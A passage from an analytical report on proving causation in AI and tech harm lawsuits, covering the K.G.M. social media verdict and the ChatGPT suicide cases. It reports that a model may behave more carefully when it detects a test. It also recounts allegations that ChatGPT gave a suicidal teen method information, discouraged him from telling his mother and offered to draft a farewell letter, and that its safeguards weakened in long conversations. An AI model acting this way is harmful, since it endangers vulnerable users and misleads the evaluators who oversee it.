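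A larger test may not help if it still leaves out the conditions of the real event. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, prove this for an idealised AI agent that always chooses what its internal model of the world predicts will work best. They assume that an observer can see everything the agent does and what follows, and that the agent correctly predicts the effects of its choices in the conditions where the observer has seen it act.

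Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, called A and B here. In the observed patients, A works for 40% and B for 60%, so the AI prefers B. Two in five of these patients have good blood pressure. The hospital now wants to use the AI for patients who take a second drug that gives all of them good blood pressure. Bellot and colleagues construct two internal models that fit every past observation equally well but disagree about the new patients:

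| | A works | B works | The AI chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed patients, either model | 40% | 60% | B |
| New patients, first model | 20% | 80% | B |
| New patients, second model | 80% | 40% | A |

We can't tell which model the AI has by observing more patients of the same kind. Three in five patients never had good blood pressure, so nobody saw how the treatments would work for them with good blood pressure. Based on the observations alone, B's advantage over A among the new patients could be anywhere from minus 40 to plus 80 percentage points.

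The paper also gives an exact condition under which past behaviour does rule out a choice. Suppose instead that 90% of the observed patients had good blood pressure, and that among them B worked for 80% and A for 50%. Then B must work for at least 72% of the new patients (80% of the 90%). A can work for at most 55%, which is 45% (50% of the 90%) plus the remaining 10%. B is better by at least 17 points, so the AI won't choose A. The prediction is possible because the observations covered most of what distinguishes the new patients.

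A chatbot doesn't necessarily choose its answers in this orderly way, so the theorem doesn't directly give limits for the poisoning case. But the evidence has the same problem. If every test conversation had been short, testers might learn very little from a million more short ones about what the chatbot does after three hours. The limit applies to predictions from past behaviour alone, and testers can often get around it by running long conversations.

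Testers may find it hard to reproduce a real conversation without the model detecting that it is a test. If a model behaves more carefully when its input looks like a test, it will fail less often in tests than in use. A random sample of real conversations largely avoids this problem, because the people in them were using the system for their own purposes.

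## K.G.M. v. Meta and YouTube: from studies of many users to one user's injury

K.G.M., a young Californian who sued over Instagram and YouTube, had to prove what using them had done to her, whereas Getty had to prove what an image generator had produced. She testified that she started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine (Fortune, 2026). She said she became addicted and that this contributed to her anxiety, depression and other psychological harms. She also sued the owners of Snapchat and TikTok, who settled shortly before the trial. Her case was the first of thousands of American social media addiction cases to reach a jury.

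### What the studies could show

The plaintiffs in the Californian cases offered eleven experts on general causation, and the companies asked Judge Carolyn Kuhl of Los Angeles Superior Court to exclude them all. In September 2025, she excluded one and limited what three others could say (*Social Media Cases*, 2025).

The psychologist Jean Twenge relied on four kinds of study, each of which leaves a different gap:

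| Kind of study | What Twenge said it showed | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Time series | Adolescent depression and loneliness rose as social media spread. | Other things changed in the same years. |
| Correlational | Heavier users are more likely to be depressed. | Depressed teenagers may use social media more. |
| Longitudinal | Heavier use comes before later depression. | Something else, such as family conflict, may cause both. |
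| Experimental | People randomly assigned to cut back for two weeks or more became less lonely and depressed. | Two weeks of cutting back may not reveal what years of childhood use did. |

Several experts combined such studies using the Bradford Hill criteria, nine considerations that help epidemiologists judge whether an association is causal. They include how strong and consistent the association is, whether the exposure came first, and whether more exposure brings more harm. Twenge found that all nine supported causation. That seems generous for specificity, meaning whether an exposure is tied to a particular disease, because teenagers become depressed for many other reasons.

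The companies objected that correlation doesn't prove causation. One of the plaintiffs' experts, the paediatrician Dimitri Christakis, had cited a survey of American high-school students in which frequent social media users had a 35% higher risk of persistent sadness, a 21% higher risk of seriously considering suicide and a 16% higher risk of making a suicide plan. Christakis conceded that sadness might lead to social media use, or that each might increase the other. Even if use caused all the extra risk, the excess shares would be only 26%, 17% and 14%, far below the 50% that the doubling rule requires. But that rule concerns specific causation, and an increase much smaller than a doubling can show that social media is capable of causing harm.

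The research was also mixed. A 2024 National Academies report found that the literature did not support the conclusion that social media changes adolescent health at the population level. A study by Orben and Przybylski found a correlation of −0.056 between hours on social media and well-being, so hours of use account for about 0.3% of the variation in well-being. One of the plaintiffs' own experts, the neuroscientist Eva Telzer, had co-written a 2025 paper that described the associations as "inconclusive". The average effect can be tiny even when a few people are seriously harmed. If heavy use badly harms two teenagers in 100 and doesn't affect the other 98, the average barely changes. A plaintiff would still need good evidence that they were among those harmed.

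Another complaint was that the experts lumped the platforms together. Christakis compared the platforms to cigarettes, saying that health officials don't need a separate study of every brand because all of them do harm in the same way. Kuhl accepted this approach, partly because the companies had given her no evidence of how their features differed over the years.

Kuhl left these disputes to the jury because California judges may exclude an expert's opinion for unsound reasoning but not for reaching a doubtful conclusion. She relied on *Garner* (2024), a case about diesel exhaust and lymphoma in which an appeals court held that moving from association to causation is a matter of informed judgement. The plaintiffs' experts in the social media cases had reviewed many studies of several kinds, whereas the expert in *Onglyza* (2023) had inferred that a diabetes drug caused heart failure from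 a single study, even though the study warned that its result might be a false positive. Kuhl ruled that a jury could reasonably hear the plaintiffs' experts, but she did not decide whether their opinions were right.

### Separating the design from the content

A federal law, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. K.G.M. therefore had to trace her harm to the platforms' design or operation, which is the feature link from the chatbot example. Her main examples were infinite scroll, which keeps adding posts so the user never reaches the end, and autoplay, which starts the next video automatically.

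The companies argued that no expert could separate the effects of the features from those of the posts. Kara Bagot, a psychiatrist who testified for the plaintiffs, couldn't name a study in which two groups saw the same posts with different features. Kuhl replied that many or most of the studies had found harm regardless of what people were viewing, which suggested that the harm came from design features the platforms shared.

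That inference seems weak. Suppose one post in 20 is harmful and the design does no damage by itself. Someone who scrolls for four hours sees four times as many harmful posts as someone who scrolls for one, so a study that recorded only hours would still find that heavy users fare worse. The experiments have the same limitation, because people who cut back on a platform see less of both its content and its features.

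The example doesn't rule out the design as a cause, however. If infinite scroll is the reason someone scrolled for four hours instead of one, it is a but-for cause of three-quarters of that person's exposure to harmful posts. In November 2025, Kuhl made a similar point when she refused to dismiss K.G.M.'s case before trial. She wrote in Los Angeles Superior Court's *Minute Order* (2025) that a feature that drives a user to keep viewing harmful content can itself be a basis for liability.

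The companies had also argued that a platform with no content would harm nobody. That is true, but it shows only that content is one but-for cause of the injury, and an injury can have several. Kuhl rejected the idea that Section 230 protects a platform whenever the harm would not have happened without someone else's post.

A better test would randomly give some users a version of the app without infinite scroll and leave everything else the same. It would show how much time the feature adds and, if it ran long enough, whether users' mental health differed between the two groups. It would be equivalent to repeating the chatbot's 1,000 test conversations with the dosage check in place.

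### One user's history

K.G.M. testified that infinite scroll had harmed her and that autoplay had contributed to her addiction. Her mother said she would never have given her daughter a phone if she had known the dangers. Such testimony is good evidence of what K.G.M. did and felt, but weaker evidence that the apps harmed her, because she can't observe how her life would have gone without them.

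Bagot had to connect the research to K.G.M. *Social Media Is Changing Children's Brains, Expert Testifies in Trial* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports that Bagot is an investigator in a study that has followed nearly 12,000 young people since they were nine or ten. She said that 25% to 30% of them were addicted to social media, and that the study had found relationships between addiction and a range of psychological illnesses.

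Bagot testified that K.G.M. was "very classically" addicted. As a child, K.G.M. had created almost two dozen accounts across the two apps and uploaded over 200 YouTube videos, and she kept going back despite being bullied. Bagot called YouTube the "machete" that cleared a path for addictions to other platforms.

This argument has two steps, and the evidence for the first is stronger. K.G.M.'s behaviour can show that she met the criteria for addiction, much as a medical record can show that a patient took Bendectin, but it can't show that the addiction caused her depression. To show causation, Bagot needed the studies and some reason to think that K.G.M. was one of the people whose illness social media had caused or worsened.

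The defence blamed other causes for K.G.M.'s mental health problems. Meta's lawyers pointed out that her father had left when she was three, that her sister had been in hospital with an eating disorder when K.G.M. was 12, and that K.G.M. often fought with her mother. According to MLex, Meta suggested that her life would have gone much the same without Instagram. Sonia Krishna, a psychiatrist who testified for the defence, blamed genetics, learning disorders, family life and bullying. She said that K.G.M.'s anxiety had begun before she used social media, and that her "heavy use" was not an addiction, as Luciano-Adams (2026) reported in *Genetics, Family History Behind Plaintiff's Mental Health Struggles, Not Social Media*.

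Evidence from two clinicians who had treated K.G.M. gave the defence some support. A therapist who saw her for years never concluded that either app was a root cause of her problems, according to Daily Journal's *Therapist says social media not primary cause of teen's mental health issues* (2026). A psychiatrist thought her problems came primarily from family conflict, according to Daily Journal's *Social media addiction trial nears close as psychiatrist cites family conflict* (2026). Their evidence is valuable because they formed their views while treating her. But social media could have made her problems worse without being a root or primary cause.

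Google's usage records, the nearest thing in this case to a log, showed that K.G.M. had averaged only half an hour a day on YouTube in recent years, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta, Google Pivot in Addiction Trial to Accuser's History* (2026). That average is evidence against a current addiction to YouTube, but it is much less informative about Bagot's theory that YouTube harmed K.G.M. in childhood.

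### Differential diagnosis

In differential diagnosis, doctors list the conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms and rule them out one by one. Experts in injury cases use the same method to choose between possible causes of an illness that has already been diagnosed. Like the elimination of floor mats and pedal errors in the Toyota cases, this requires a complete list of possible causes. Many people become depressed for reasons that nobody ever identifies, so ruling out every known cause but one doesn't prove that the remaining one is responsible.

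A clinician also needs outside evidence before putting a cause on the list. The expert Kuhl excluded, Lotte Rubaek, is a Danish psychologist who has long treated young people who harm themselves. Kuhl accepted that Rubaek could assess her patients' injuries and their causes. But Rubaek had not researched how design features affect adolescents in general or studied the literature thoroughly, so she could not testify that notifications or filters cause self-harm.

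The method works best when one cause excludes the others. If a patient has a rash from either a new soap or a new drug, evidence against the soap is evidence for the drug. It works badly when causes act together. Suppose researchers follow four groups of 1,000 teenagers and count how many become depressed. The figures are invented, and the groups are otherwise alike:

| | Moderate social media use | Compulsive use |
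|---|---|---|
| Calm home | 50 | 100 |
| Family conflict | 100 | 300 |

Of the 300 depressed teenagers with both problems, about 200 would have avoided depression if they had used social media moderately, and about 200 would have avoided it if their homes had been calm. Each cause is therefore 67% likely to be a but-for cause of a given teenager's depression. The percentages add up to more than 100 because many of these teenagers became depressed only through the combination. A clinician who ruled out social media after finding serious family conflict, or the reverse, would usually be wrong.

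Both sides' experts described causes that could interact in this way. Krishna thought K.G.M. used social media to cope with other problems. Those problems would then help explain her use, but the use could still have made them worse. Bagot said that family and school troubles had not contributed to the addiction, but that they and social media had interacted over time to worsen K.G.M.'s mental health. Such an interaction is plausible, but it makes it much harder to say how much of the harm she would have avoided without the apps.

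How a person responds to treatment can sometimes separate possible causes. Krishna pointed out that K.G.M.'s grades improved once her school addressed her learning disabilities, and that her therapists had never tried an intervention for social media. The first point is evidence that the learning disabilities mattered. The second seems to help neither side, because without an attempt to reduce her use, nobody could see whether she would have improved.

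### What the jury decided

On March 25, 2026, the jury found against both companies. On Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form — Meta* (2026), it found that Meta had been negligent in designing or operating Instagram, and that this negligence was "a substantial factor in causing harm to K.G.M." On the court's *Verdict Form — YouTube* (2026), it made the same findings about YouTube, and also found that YouTube's failure to warn of the danger was a substantial factor. The jurors split 10–2, and California requires nine of the 12 to agree.

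The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. Meta has to pay 70% of the total, or $4.2 million, and Google the other 30%. Like the percentages in the Tesla case, these are shares of responsibility, not probabilities. They can't mean that Instagram caused 70% of K.G.M.'s illness, because they divide all the responsibility between Meta and Google and assign none to her family, her school or the two companies that settled.

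Thomson Reuters (2026) stresses that a substantial factor need not be the only cause, but the same is true of a but-for cause. The choice of test matters if K.G.M. would have spent the same hours scrolling on TikTok had Instagram never existed. Under a strict but-for test, Instagram and TikTok could each escape liability by pointing to the other. A jury applying the substantial-factor test can find that both contributed. Bagot's own testimony made the problem with the but-for test more acute, because if an addiction transfers easily from one platform to another, removing one platform may not prevent it.

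The difference is smaller if jurors are given an optional sentence in California's standard jury instruction, under which conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it. Jurors who follow that sentence are applying something close to the but-for test. To find for K.G.M., they would have to reject Krishna's view that her mental health would have been the same without social media. Jurors who aren't given the sentence could find for her while unsure whether Krishna is right.

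The forms referred to "harm" without specifying which harm. Nobody can become addicted to social media without using it, so if jurors counted K.G.M.'s addiction as the harm, they didn't need a risk ratio to connect it to the apps. They still had to decide whether the design or the content had caused it. Depression is different because many people who rarely use social media also suffer from it. The verdict therefore doesn't establish that either app caused K.G.M.'s depression, or that she would have been well without them. It also doesn't identify which feature harmed her or establish that the apps harmed any other teenager.

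### Critics and the tobacco comparison

Critics doubt that the jury could separate harm caused by content from harm caused by the platforms' features. According to AEI, a Washington think tank, the court told jurors that they couldn't hold a company liable for allowing or recommending other people's content. K.G.M. had been bullied online, and Krishna accepted that this might have harmed her. The jurors had to leave out any harm from the bullying but could include harm from features that kept her coming back to it.

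Kuhl had acknowledged in September 2025 that this might not be easy, but thought juries do similar work all the time. A worker who becomes depressed after an unlawful dismissal may also be going through a divorce, and the jury has to decide how much of the depression the employer caused. This fairly describes what courts do, but it doesn't show that juries do it accurately, because nobody can check their answers afterwards.

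R Street Institute's *What K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms Means for Liability and Free Speech* warns that the distinction between design and content could lose all meaning for AI systems, since almost everything they produce reflects some design decision. This is a serious problem for deciding what the law should protect, but it may be less serious for proving causation, because an investigator can change one design decision and see whether the output changes.

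In the Social Media Victims Law Center's press release *Court Denies Meta and Google's Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026), K.G.M.'s lawyers describe the case as the technology industry's "Big Tobacco" moment. They mean mainly that the trial revealed what executives knew. The jury saw internal YouTube documents, including one that gave the goal as "not viewership, it's viewer addiction". Such documents are strong evidence about the company's conduct, and they make it more believable that the features work as the plaintiffs say, since the people who built the features could measure how users responded. But the documents contain no information about what made K.G.M. ill.

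The comparison is weakest on specific causation. Smokers develop lung cancer at more than ten times the rate of people who have never smoked, so smoking accounts for over 90% of cases among smokers. The same calculation gives 26% for the largest figure Christakis took from the student survey. Studies of compulsive use may find stronger effects than studies of frequent use, and K.G.M.'s use was far from average. Still, a jury could be fairly confident that smoking caused a smoker's lung cancer without knowing anything else about the person. It would need to know more before concluding that Instagram caused a frequent user's depression, which is why so much of this trial was about one family.

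### After the verdict

On June 9, 2026, Kuhl refused to set the verdict aside or order a new trial, as Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026) reported. According to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, she found "substantial evidence" that Instagram's features had caused K.G.M.'s harms, including her addiction, regardless of what content K.G.M. had viewed, and reached a similar conclusion about YouTube. Under that standard, a verdict stands if a reasonable jury could have reached it, even if the judge would have decided differently.

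Both companies had appealed by mid-July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). Section 230 and the First Amendment will probably be central to the appeals. According to The Race to the Bottom's *K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, the companies may also argue that K.G.M. had too little evidence that design features were a substantial factor in her injuries.

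K.G.M.'s case was one of three test cases, and in June MediaPost expected the second to go to trial in late July. Later plaintiffs can use much of the same research and many of the same internal documents to prove general causation, but a jury will still need to examine each plaintiff's medical records, family history and use of the apps.

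## The ChatGPT death cases: what conversation logs show and leave open

In K.G.M.'s trial, the closest thing to a log was a record of how long she had spent on YouTube. The families suing OpenAI over suicides often have a much fuller record, because ChatGPT saves users' messages and its replies.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old high-school student in California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025. His parents searched his devices and found months of conversations with ChatGPT, and in August they sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. Both sides rely on the same log, but their claims about it are still allegations.

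*Raine* is now one of twelve California cases that Judge Stephen Murphy coordinated as JCCP 5431, the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases, so that one judge could manage them (San Francisco Superior Court, *Order Re: Petition for Coordination*, 2026). OpenAI supported the coordination and Adam's father opposed it. Eight of the twelve cases were in the lawyers' original petition. Five of those eight concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026).

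The number of lawsuits has since grown. Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, reported about two dozen in July, with plaintiffs' lawyers expecting at least 50. By December 1 there were 33 coordinated cases before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The two sides were still arguing over whether ChatGPT is a product or, as OpenAI says, a service. The strict rules on defective products would not apply to a service, but the families would have to prove causation either way. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), an article from the University of Minnesota, the negligence and wrongful-death claims are likely to depend on causation and on the facts of each case.

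### Two readings of one log

The Raines' *First Amended Complaint*, from October 2025, relies heavily on statistics from Adam's conversations with ChatGPT. Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times. OpenAI's moderation software, which scores messages for signs of self-harm and other dangers, flagged 377 of his messages, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. The family alleges that ChatGPT nevertheless gave him information about methods, discouraged him from confiding in his mother and offered to help him write a farewell letter.

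OpenAI answered in November 2025 that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. It also pointed to his statement that he had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used the chatbot (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*, 2025). He had told ChatGPT that people he turned to for help ignored him, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). OpenAI added that he was taking a medication that could make suicidal thoughts worse (TechCrunch, *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan*).

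These counts can all be correct. If 100 referrals each answered a different flagged message, 277 flagged messages would still have received no referral. The totals also overlap, because referring someone to a suicide hotline counts as mentioning suicide. So the figure of 1,275 mixes warnings with anything harmful that ChatGPT wrote, while OpenAI's figure of 100 leaves out what ChatGPT wrote after each referral. Judging either claim requires reading the messages in order.

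OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) objected that the original complaint quoted "selective portions" of the chats. OpenAI gave the transcripts to the court under seal, and by December 17 the family had chosen to keep only some of them sealed. The objection has some merit, but OpenAI's own examples are also selective.

### What a log proves

A complete and genuine log is good evidence of four things:

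- **Exposure.** It proves that ChatGPT gave this user these answers, which is the output link. Nobody needs a market share or a failure rate.
- **Sequence.** It can show whether the user described a plan before or after ChatGPT discussed one.
- **Wording.** It shows whether an answer warned the user, stayed neutral or encouraged him.
- **What the user reported.** It proves that he wrote something, but not that it was true. A teenager who writes that nobody has noticed his distress may be mistaken. He may also hide the purpose of a question. OpenAI says Adam got around its safeguards, while his family says ChatGPT showed him how.

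The moderation scores need more careful interpretation than the messages. If OpenAI's software produced them at the time, as the family alleges, they help to prove what the company could have known while Adam was alive. If someone ran the software on the saved messages afterwards, they prove only that it could detect the risk. The scores also vary greatly in accuracy. The family cites OpenAI's statement that the software can detect self-harm content with up to 99.8% accuracy, but also alleges that the last photograph Adam uploaded, which showed preparations for his death, scored 0% for self-harm risk.

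### What Adam would have done without ChatGPT

It is much harder to prove from a conversation log that ChatGPT's responses caused Adam's death, because the log can't show what would have happened without them. He might have confided in someone, found similar information elsewhere or died anyway.

His earlier suicidal thoughts are hardly in dispute, because his parents' own complaint quotes him telling ChatGPT that he had been suicidal since he was about 11. They mean he was already at higher risk than most teenagers, but they don't rule out ChatGPT as a cause. An existing vulnerability and a new influence can both be but-for causes, as with family conflict and social media in K.G.M.'s case.

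His family says he had these thoughts for about five years before his first attempt in March 2025, by which time he was spending nearly four hours a day on ChatGPT. This sequence supports their case, but it would look the same if a worsening illness had caused both the long conversations and the attempts.

According to the *First Amended Complaint*, Adam wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plans where someone would find it and try to stop him, and ChatGPT urged him not to. This exchange is more informative because he had said what he wanted to do, which comes unusually close to direct evidence of what would have happened if ChatGPT had not discouraged him. It still doesn't show whether he would have left the sign, or whether his family would have found it in time.

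He had also told ChatGPT that he planned to die in August, but he died in April. Even if OpenAI could show that he would probably have carried out the later plan, anything that brought his death forward by four months was a cause of it, for the reason Greenland and Robins gave about hastened disease. Someone could also have helped him during those four months. But the log doesn't show why he acted sooner, and the reason may have had nothing to do with ChatGPT.

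OpenAI's 100 referrals also suggest that one more would have achieved little, much as another chime might not have made the Tesla driver look up. In September 2025, a group of clinicians recommended that ChatGPT respond to any suicidal thoughts by saying that it isn't human and directing the user to someone they trust or, in the United States, to the 988 crisis line. By OpenAI's count, ChatGPT was already doing much of this.

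The family's case is therefore stronger if the missing safeguard would have ended the conversations or alerted his parents. According to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), the company introduced parental controls in September 2025, and parents who use them receive safety notifications about their teenagers. A notification would have given the Raines information they say they didn't have. But the log can't show what they would have done with it, so that evidence has to come from them.

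### Coincidence among a billion users

OpenAI reported in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. The World Health Organization estimates that 727,000 people died by suicide in 2021, or about nine in every 100,000. If ChatGPT had no effect on suicide, and its users were otherwise like everyone else, the expected number of deaths among them would be:

1,200,000,000 × 9/100,000 = 108,000 a year

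That is about 2,100 a week. The true number would differ somewhat, because ChatGPT's users are not a random sample of the world's population. But with this many users, many people will have used ChatGPT within days of their deaths by coincidence. Someone's use of ChatGPT, even shortly before dying, therefore does not by itself prove that it caused the death.

The Raines overlook the background suicide rate in one of their arguments. They cite a September 2025 interview in which Altman estimated that about 1,500 people a week had probably talked about suicide with ChatGPT and still died, and they treat this as an admission that OpenAI faces an epidemic. ChatGPT then had roughly 700 million weekly users, according to the petition that The Volokh Conspiracy published. At a suicide rate of nine per 100,000 a year, about 1,200 of them would have died by suicide each week even if ChatGPT had no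 effect. Altman's figure looks like an estimate based on the background rate, not a count of people whom ChatGPT harmed.

The small number of lawsuits doesn't support OpenAI much either. Treating 33 cases among more than a billion users as proof that ChatGPT is safe would repeat the Post Office's mistake about Horizon. Families can sue only if they learn about the conversations. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died in April 2026, and his family heard nothing for three months while investigators examined his devices.

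Because use alone proves little, the families have to rely on the content and timing of the conversations. In the Habib case, Mathias's father told KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* that "eudaimonia", an ancient Greek term for living well, and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. Mathias had written about "the flourishing mind" on the back of one of his paintings. An unusual phrase that appears first in a chatbot's answers and then in a user's own writing is a trace of influence, like the overdose that was exactly 2.2 times too large.

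But if Mathias made the painting before those sessions, the phrase can't have come from them. The San Francisco Focal reported that he had also been reading a book about the Stoic philosopher Marcus Aurelius, and he could have picked up the idea there. Even if the phrase clearly came from ChatGPT, that would prove only that ChatGPT had influenced his thinking, not that it led to his death.

Some rough arithmetic shows how much content might add. Suppose that 1,000 users die by suicide after discussing it with a chatbot, and that 50 of them would have lived without it. In some logs, the user is about to ask someone for help and the chatbot discourages it. Suppose this happens in 30% of those 50 cases and in 2% of the other 950:

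| Would have lived without the chatbot | Deaths | Logs of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 50 | 15 |
| No | 950 | 19 |

The chatbot made the difference in 15 of these 34 cases, or 44%, compared with 5% of all the deaths. If it made the difference in 100 of the 1,000 deaths instead of 50, the share would be 30 of 48, or about 63%. The content of a conversation can therefore greatly raise the probability that the chatbot made the difference, but nobody can measure these percentages, because nobody knows which users would have lived without the chatbot. A jury would have to estimate them from the rest of the evidence and its understanding of people.

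### OpenAI's figure for users in crisis

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* that 0.15% of ChatGPT users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The same share of 1.2 billion weekly users would be 1.8 million people.

The estimate is useful evidence of foreseeability, because a company that publishes it can't easily claim such conversations are too rare to plan for. But a figure published in October 2025 doesn't prove what OpenAI knew in April.

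The 0.15% figure can't show whether ChatGPT makes people more suicidal, because it includes no comparison with similar people who didn't use a chatbot and doesn't record whether the conversations left people better or worse. Multiplying it by 52 wouldn't give a yearly total either, because many of the same people will appear in more than one week. Small errors also matter when the signs are this rare. If the method wrongly flagged one in 2,000 of the users who showed no such signs, those mistakes would make up a third of the 0.15%.

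The estimate makes coincidence harder to rule out, because people who are planning suicide are at far higher risk than average before they talk to a chatbot. A death soon after a conversation about suicide plans may mean that the conversation was harmful, or only that someone already in great danger had told ChatGPT about it.

### Do chatbots cause such crises?

The families also need evidence of general causation, meaning that a chatbot can cause or worsen a suicidal crisis. The petition for coordination states that chatbots "can cause psychosis in unsuspecting users", but some of its sources don't closely match the claims they are cited for. For the claim that human-like mannerisms are foreseeably harmful, it cites a pilot study of chatbots intended to reduce the psychological burden on young cancer patients.

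Better evidence exists, though it is mostly indirect. Fang and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 981 adults to use ChatGPT in different ways for four weeks, for example by text or by voice. People who used it more each day were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable. But the researchers randomised the type of use, not the amount, so lonely people may have chosen to use it more. Everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so the trial also couldn't show how they would have fared without one.

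*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz et al., 2025) made the comparison that Fang's trial lacked. It gave about half of 210 adults with mental health problems access to Therabot, a purpose-built therapy chatbot, and put the rest on a waiting list. After four weeks, symptoms of depression had fallen more than twice as much in the Therabot group. Staff supervised the conversations, so the result is weak evidence about how an unsupervised general chatbot affects a teenager. It does make it plausible that chatbots help some people and harm others, and an overall suicide rate could hide both effects, as in the earlier overdose example.

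Larger studies of ordinary use are observational. For *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, Perlis and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 21,000 people and found that daily users had roughly 30% higher odds of at least moderate depression. As with the student survey in K.G.M.'s case, the depression may have come before the AI use. Even if use caused the whole difference, the excess share of cases among daily users would be at most about 23%.

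A Danish study is the closest match to the families' allegations. Olsen and colleagues (2026), in *Potentially Harmful Consequences of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Chatbot Use Among Patients With Mental Illness*, searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for mentions of chatbots and identified 38 patients whose chatbot use might have harmed them, for instance by reinforcing delusions. The true number could be higher, because doctors don't always ask about chatbots or write down the answer, or lower, because a note that a patient got worse while using a chatbot doesn't prove that the chatbot was responsible.

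Together these studies make it credible that chatbots worsen some people's crises, but they don't establish that chatbots cause suicides, and none compared suicide rates with and without a chatbot. If the suicide rate were nine per 100,000 people a year, a year-long trial would need about 18 million users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% increase. Detecting a doubling would take about 260,000 in each. OpenAI has enough users to run such a trial by giving some of them a safer version before others, but it would also have to find out which of them had died.

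Courts don't always require such a study. Kozinski's example of a restaurant whose customers all fall ill shows that a pattern can be persuasive without a known mechanism. In the ChatGPT cases, by contrast, it is easy to understand how encouragement might influence a suicidal person, but nobody has measured how often it changes the outcome.

### A person's own act

Even if a jury decided that Adam would have lived without ChatGPT, OpenAI could argue that his own act was a superseding cause, a later event that relieves the defendant of responsibility for what follows. This doctrine is part of proximate cause, so it applies even when the defendant's conduct passes the but-for test.

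American courts traditionally treated suicide as a superseding cause, with exceptions for defendants such as hospitals and jails that had the person in their care. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeals court added that a defendant could be liable for the death if their negligence caused a mental illness that produced an uncontrollable impulse to commit suicide. A merely negligent defendant was still not liable if the person understood the act and could control the impulse.

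In its answer to the lawsuit, OpenAI attributes the harm at least partly to Adam's "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT, and notes that its terms prohibit asking for advice about self-harm, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI denies ChatGPT's responsibility in lawsuit over liability for teen's suicide*. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". The family also alleges that his use was reasonably foreseeable and that ChatGPT's design was a substantial factor in his death.

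The family's reply relies on the legal idea that an act shouldn't break the chain of causation if the danger of that act is what made the defendant's conduct careless. A pharmacist who negligently leaves out a warning about overdoses can't escape liability just because the patient overdosed. This seems persuasive on foreseeability, because OpenAI trains ChatGPT to respond to suicidal users and so must expect to have some. The log also supports the argument by showing how openly Adam described his intentions.

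It helps much less with the test in *Tate*. His wish for someone to stop him might mean that he couldn't control the impulse by himself, or that he was still undecided and could have chosen differently. Psychiatrists could disagree about which was true even after reading every message.

Companies have used a similar defence in cases about music. In the 1980s, parents sued the singer Ozzy Osbourne, saying their son had killed himself after listening to the song "Suicide Solution". Character.AI, another chatbot company, cited that case when a mother sued it over her son's suicide. ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides* reports that in May 2025 Judge Anne Conway nevertheless allowed the product-liability and wrongful-death claims to proceed.

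Conway did not decide whether the chatbot had caused the death. The comparison with a song is fairly weak on causation, because a recording is the same for every listener, while a chatbot's answer depends on what one user has just written. The log can therefore show that the chatbot responded to a particular person's plans.

### Which design choice was responsible?

The family must also prove the feature link, meaning that a flaw in ChatGPT's design produced the harmful answers. The *First Amended Complaint* offers two partly competing explanations.

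One is that ChatGPT's safeguards weaken during long conversations. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that they "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". The family also cites tests of GPT-4o, the model Adam used. GPT-4o handled requests for self-harm instructions correctly 100% of the time when testers asked a single question, but only 73.5% of the time in conversations with several turns. These results are good evidence that the weakness was real and that the earlier tests had missed it. Like Getty's tests, they don't show how often ordinary users got a harmful answer.

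The other explanation is that OpenAI removed a rule. According to the family, the company's guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse to discuss self-harm until May 2024, when OpenAI replaced that rule with instructions to keep the conversation going. The family calls the explanation about long conversations a "distraction" from this change, and says ChatGPT sometimes gave Adam no warning even in a first exchange.

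The log can help to choose between the two explanations. If harmful answers appeared at the start of new conversations, the length of those conversations can't explain them, although ChatGPT's memory of earlier chats might. If they appeared only after hundreds of messages, the weakening of the safeguards becomes a more likely explanation. But the log contains only answers from the system as OpenAI had designed it. To find out how ChatGPT would have answered under the old rule, an expert would have to restore that rule and rerun the conversations.

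## Replaying failed AI agents: what counterfactual reruns establish

An expert who restored OpenAI's old rule and reran Adam Raine's conversations would be doing a counterfactual replay. Researchers have so far tried this method mostly on AI agents, which are language models that carry out multi-step tasks using software tools such as email or a database. Agents often do the harm themselves, for example by paying the wrong person or deleting the wrong file, so replaying their actions can provide evidence about the harm link as well as the feature link.

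### How a replay works

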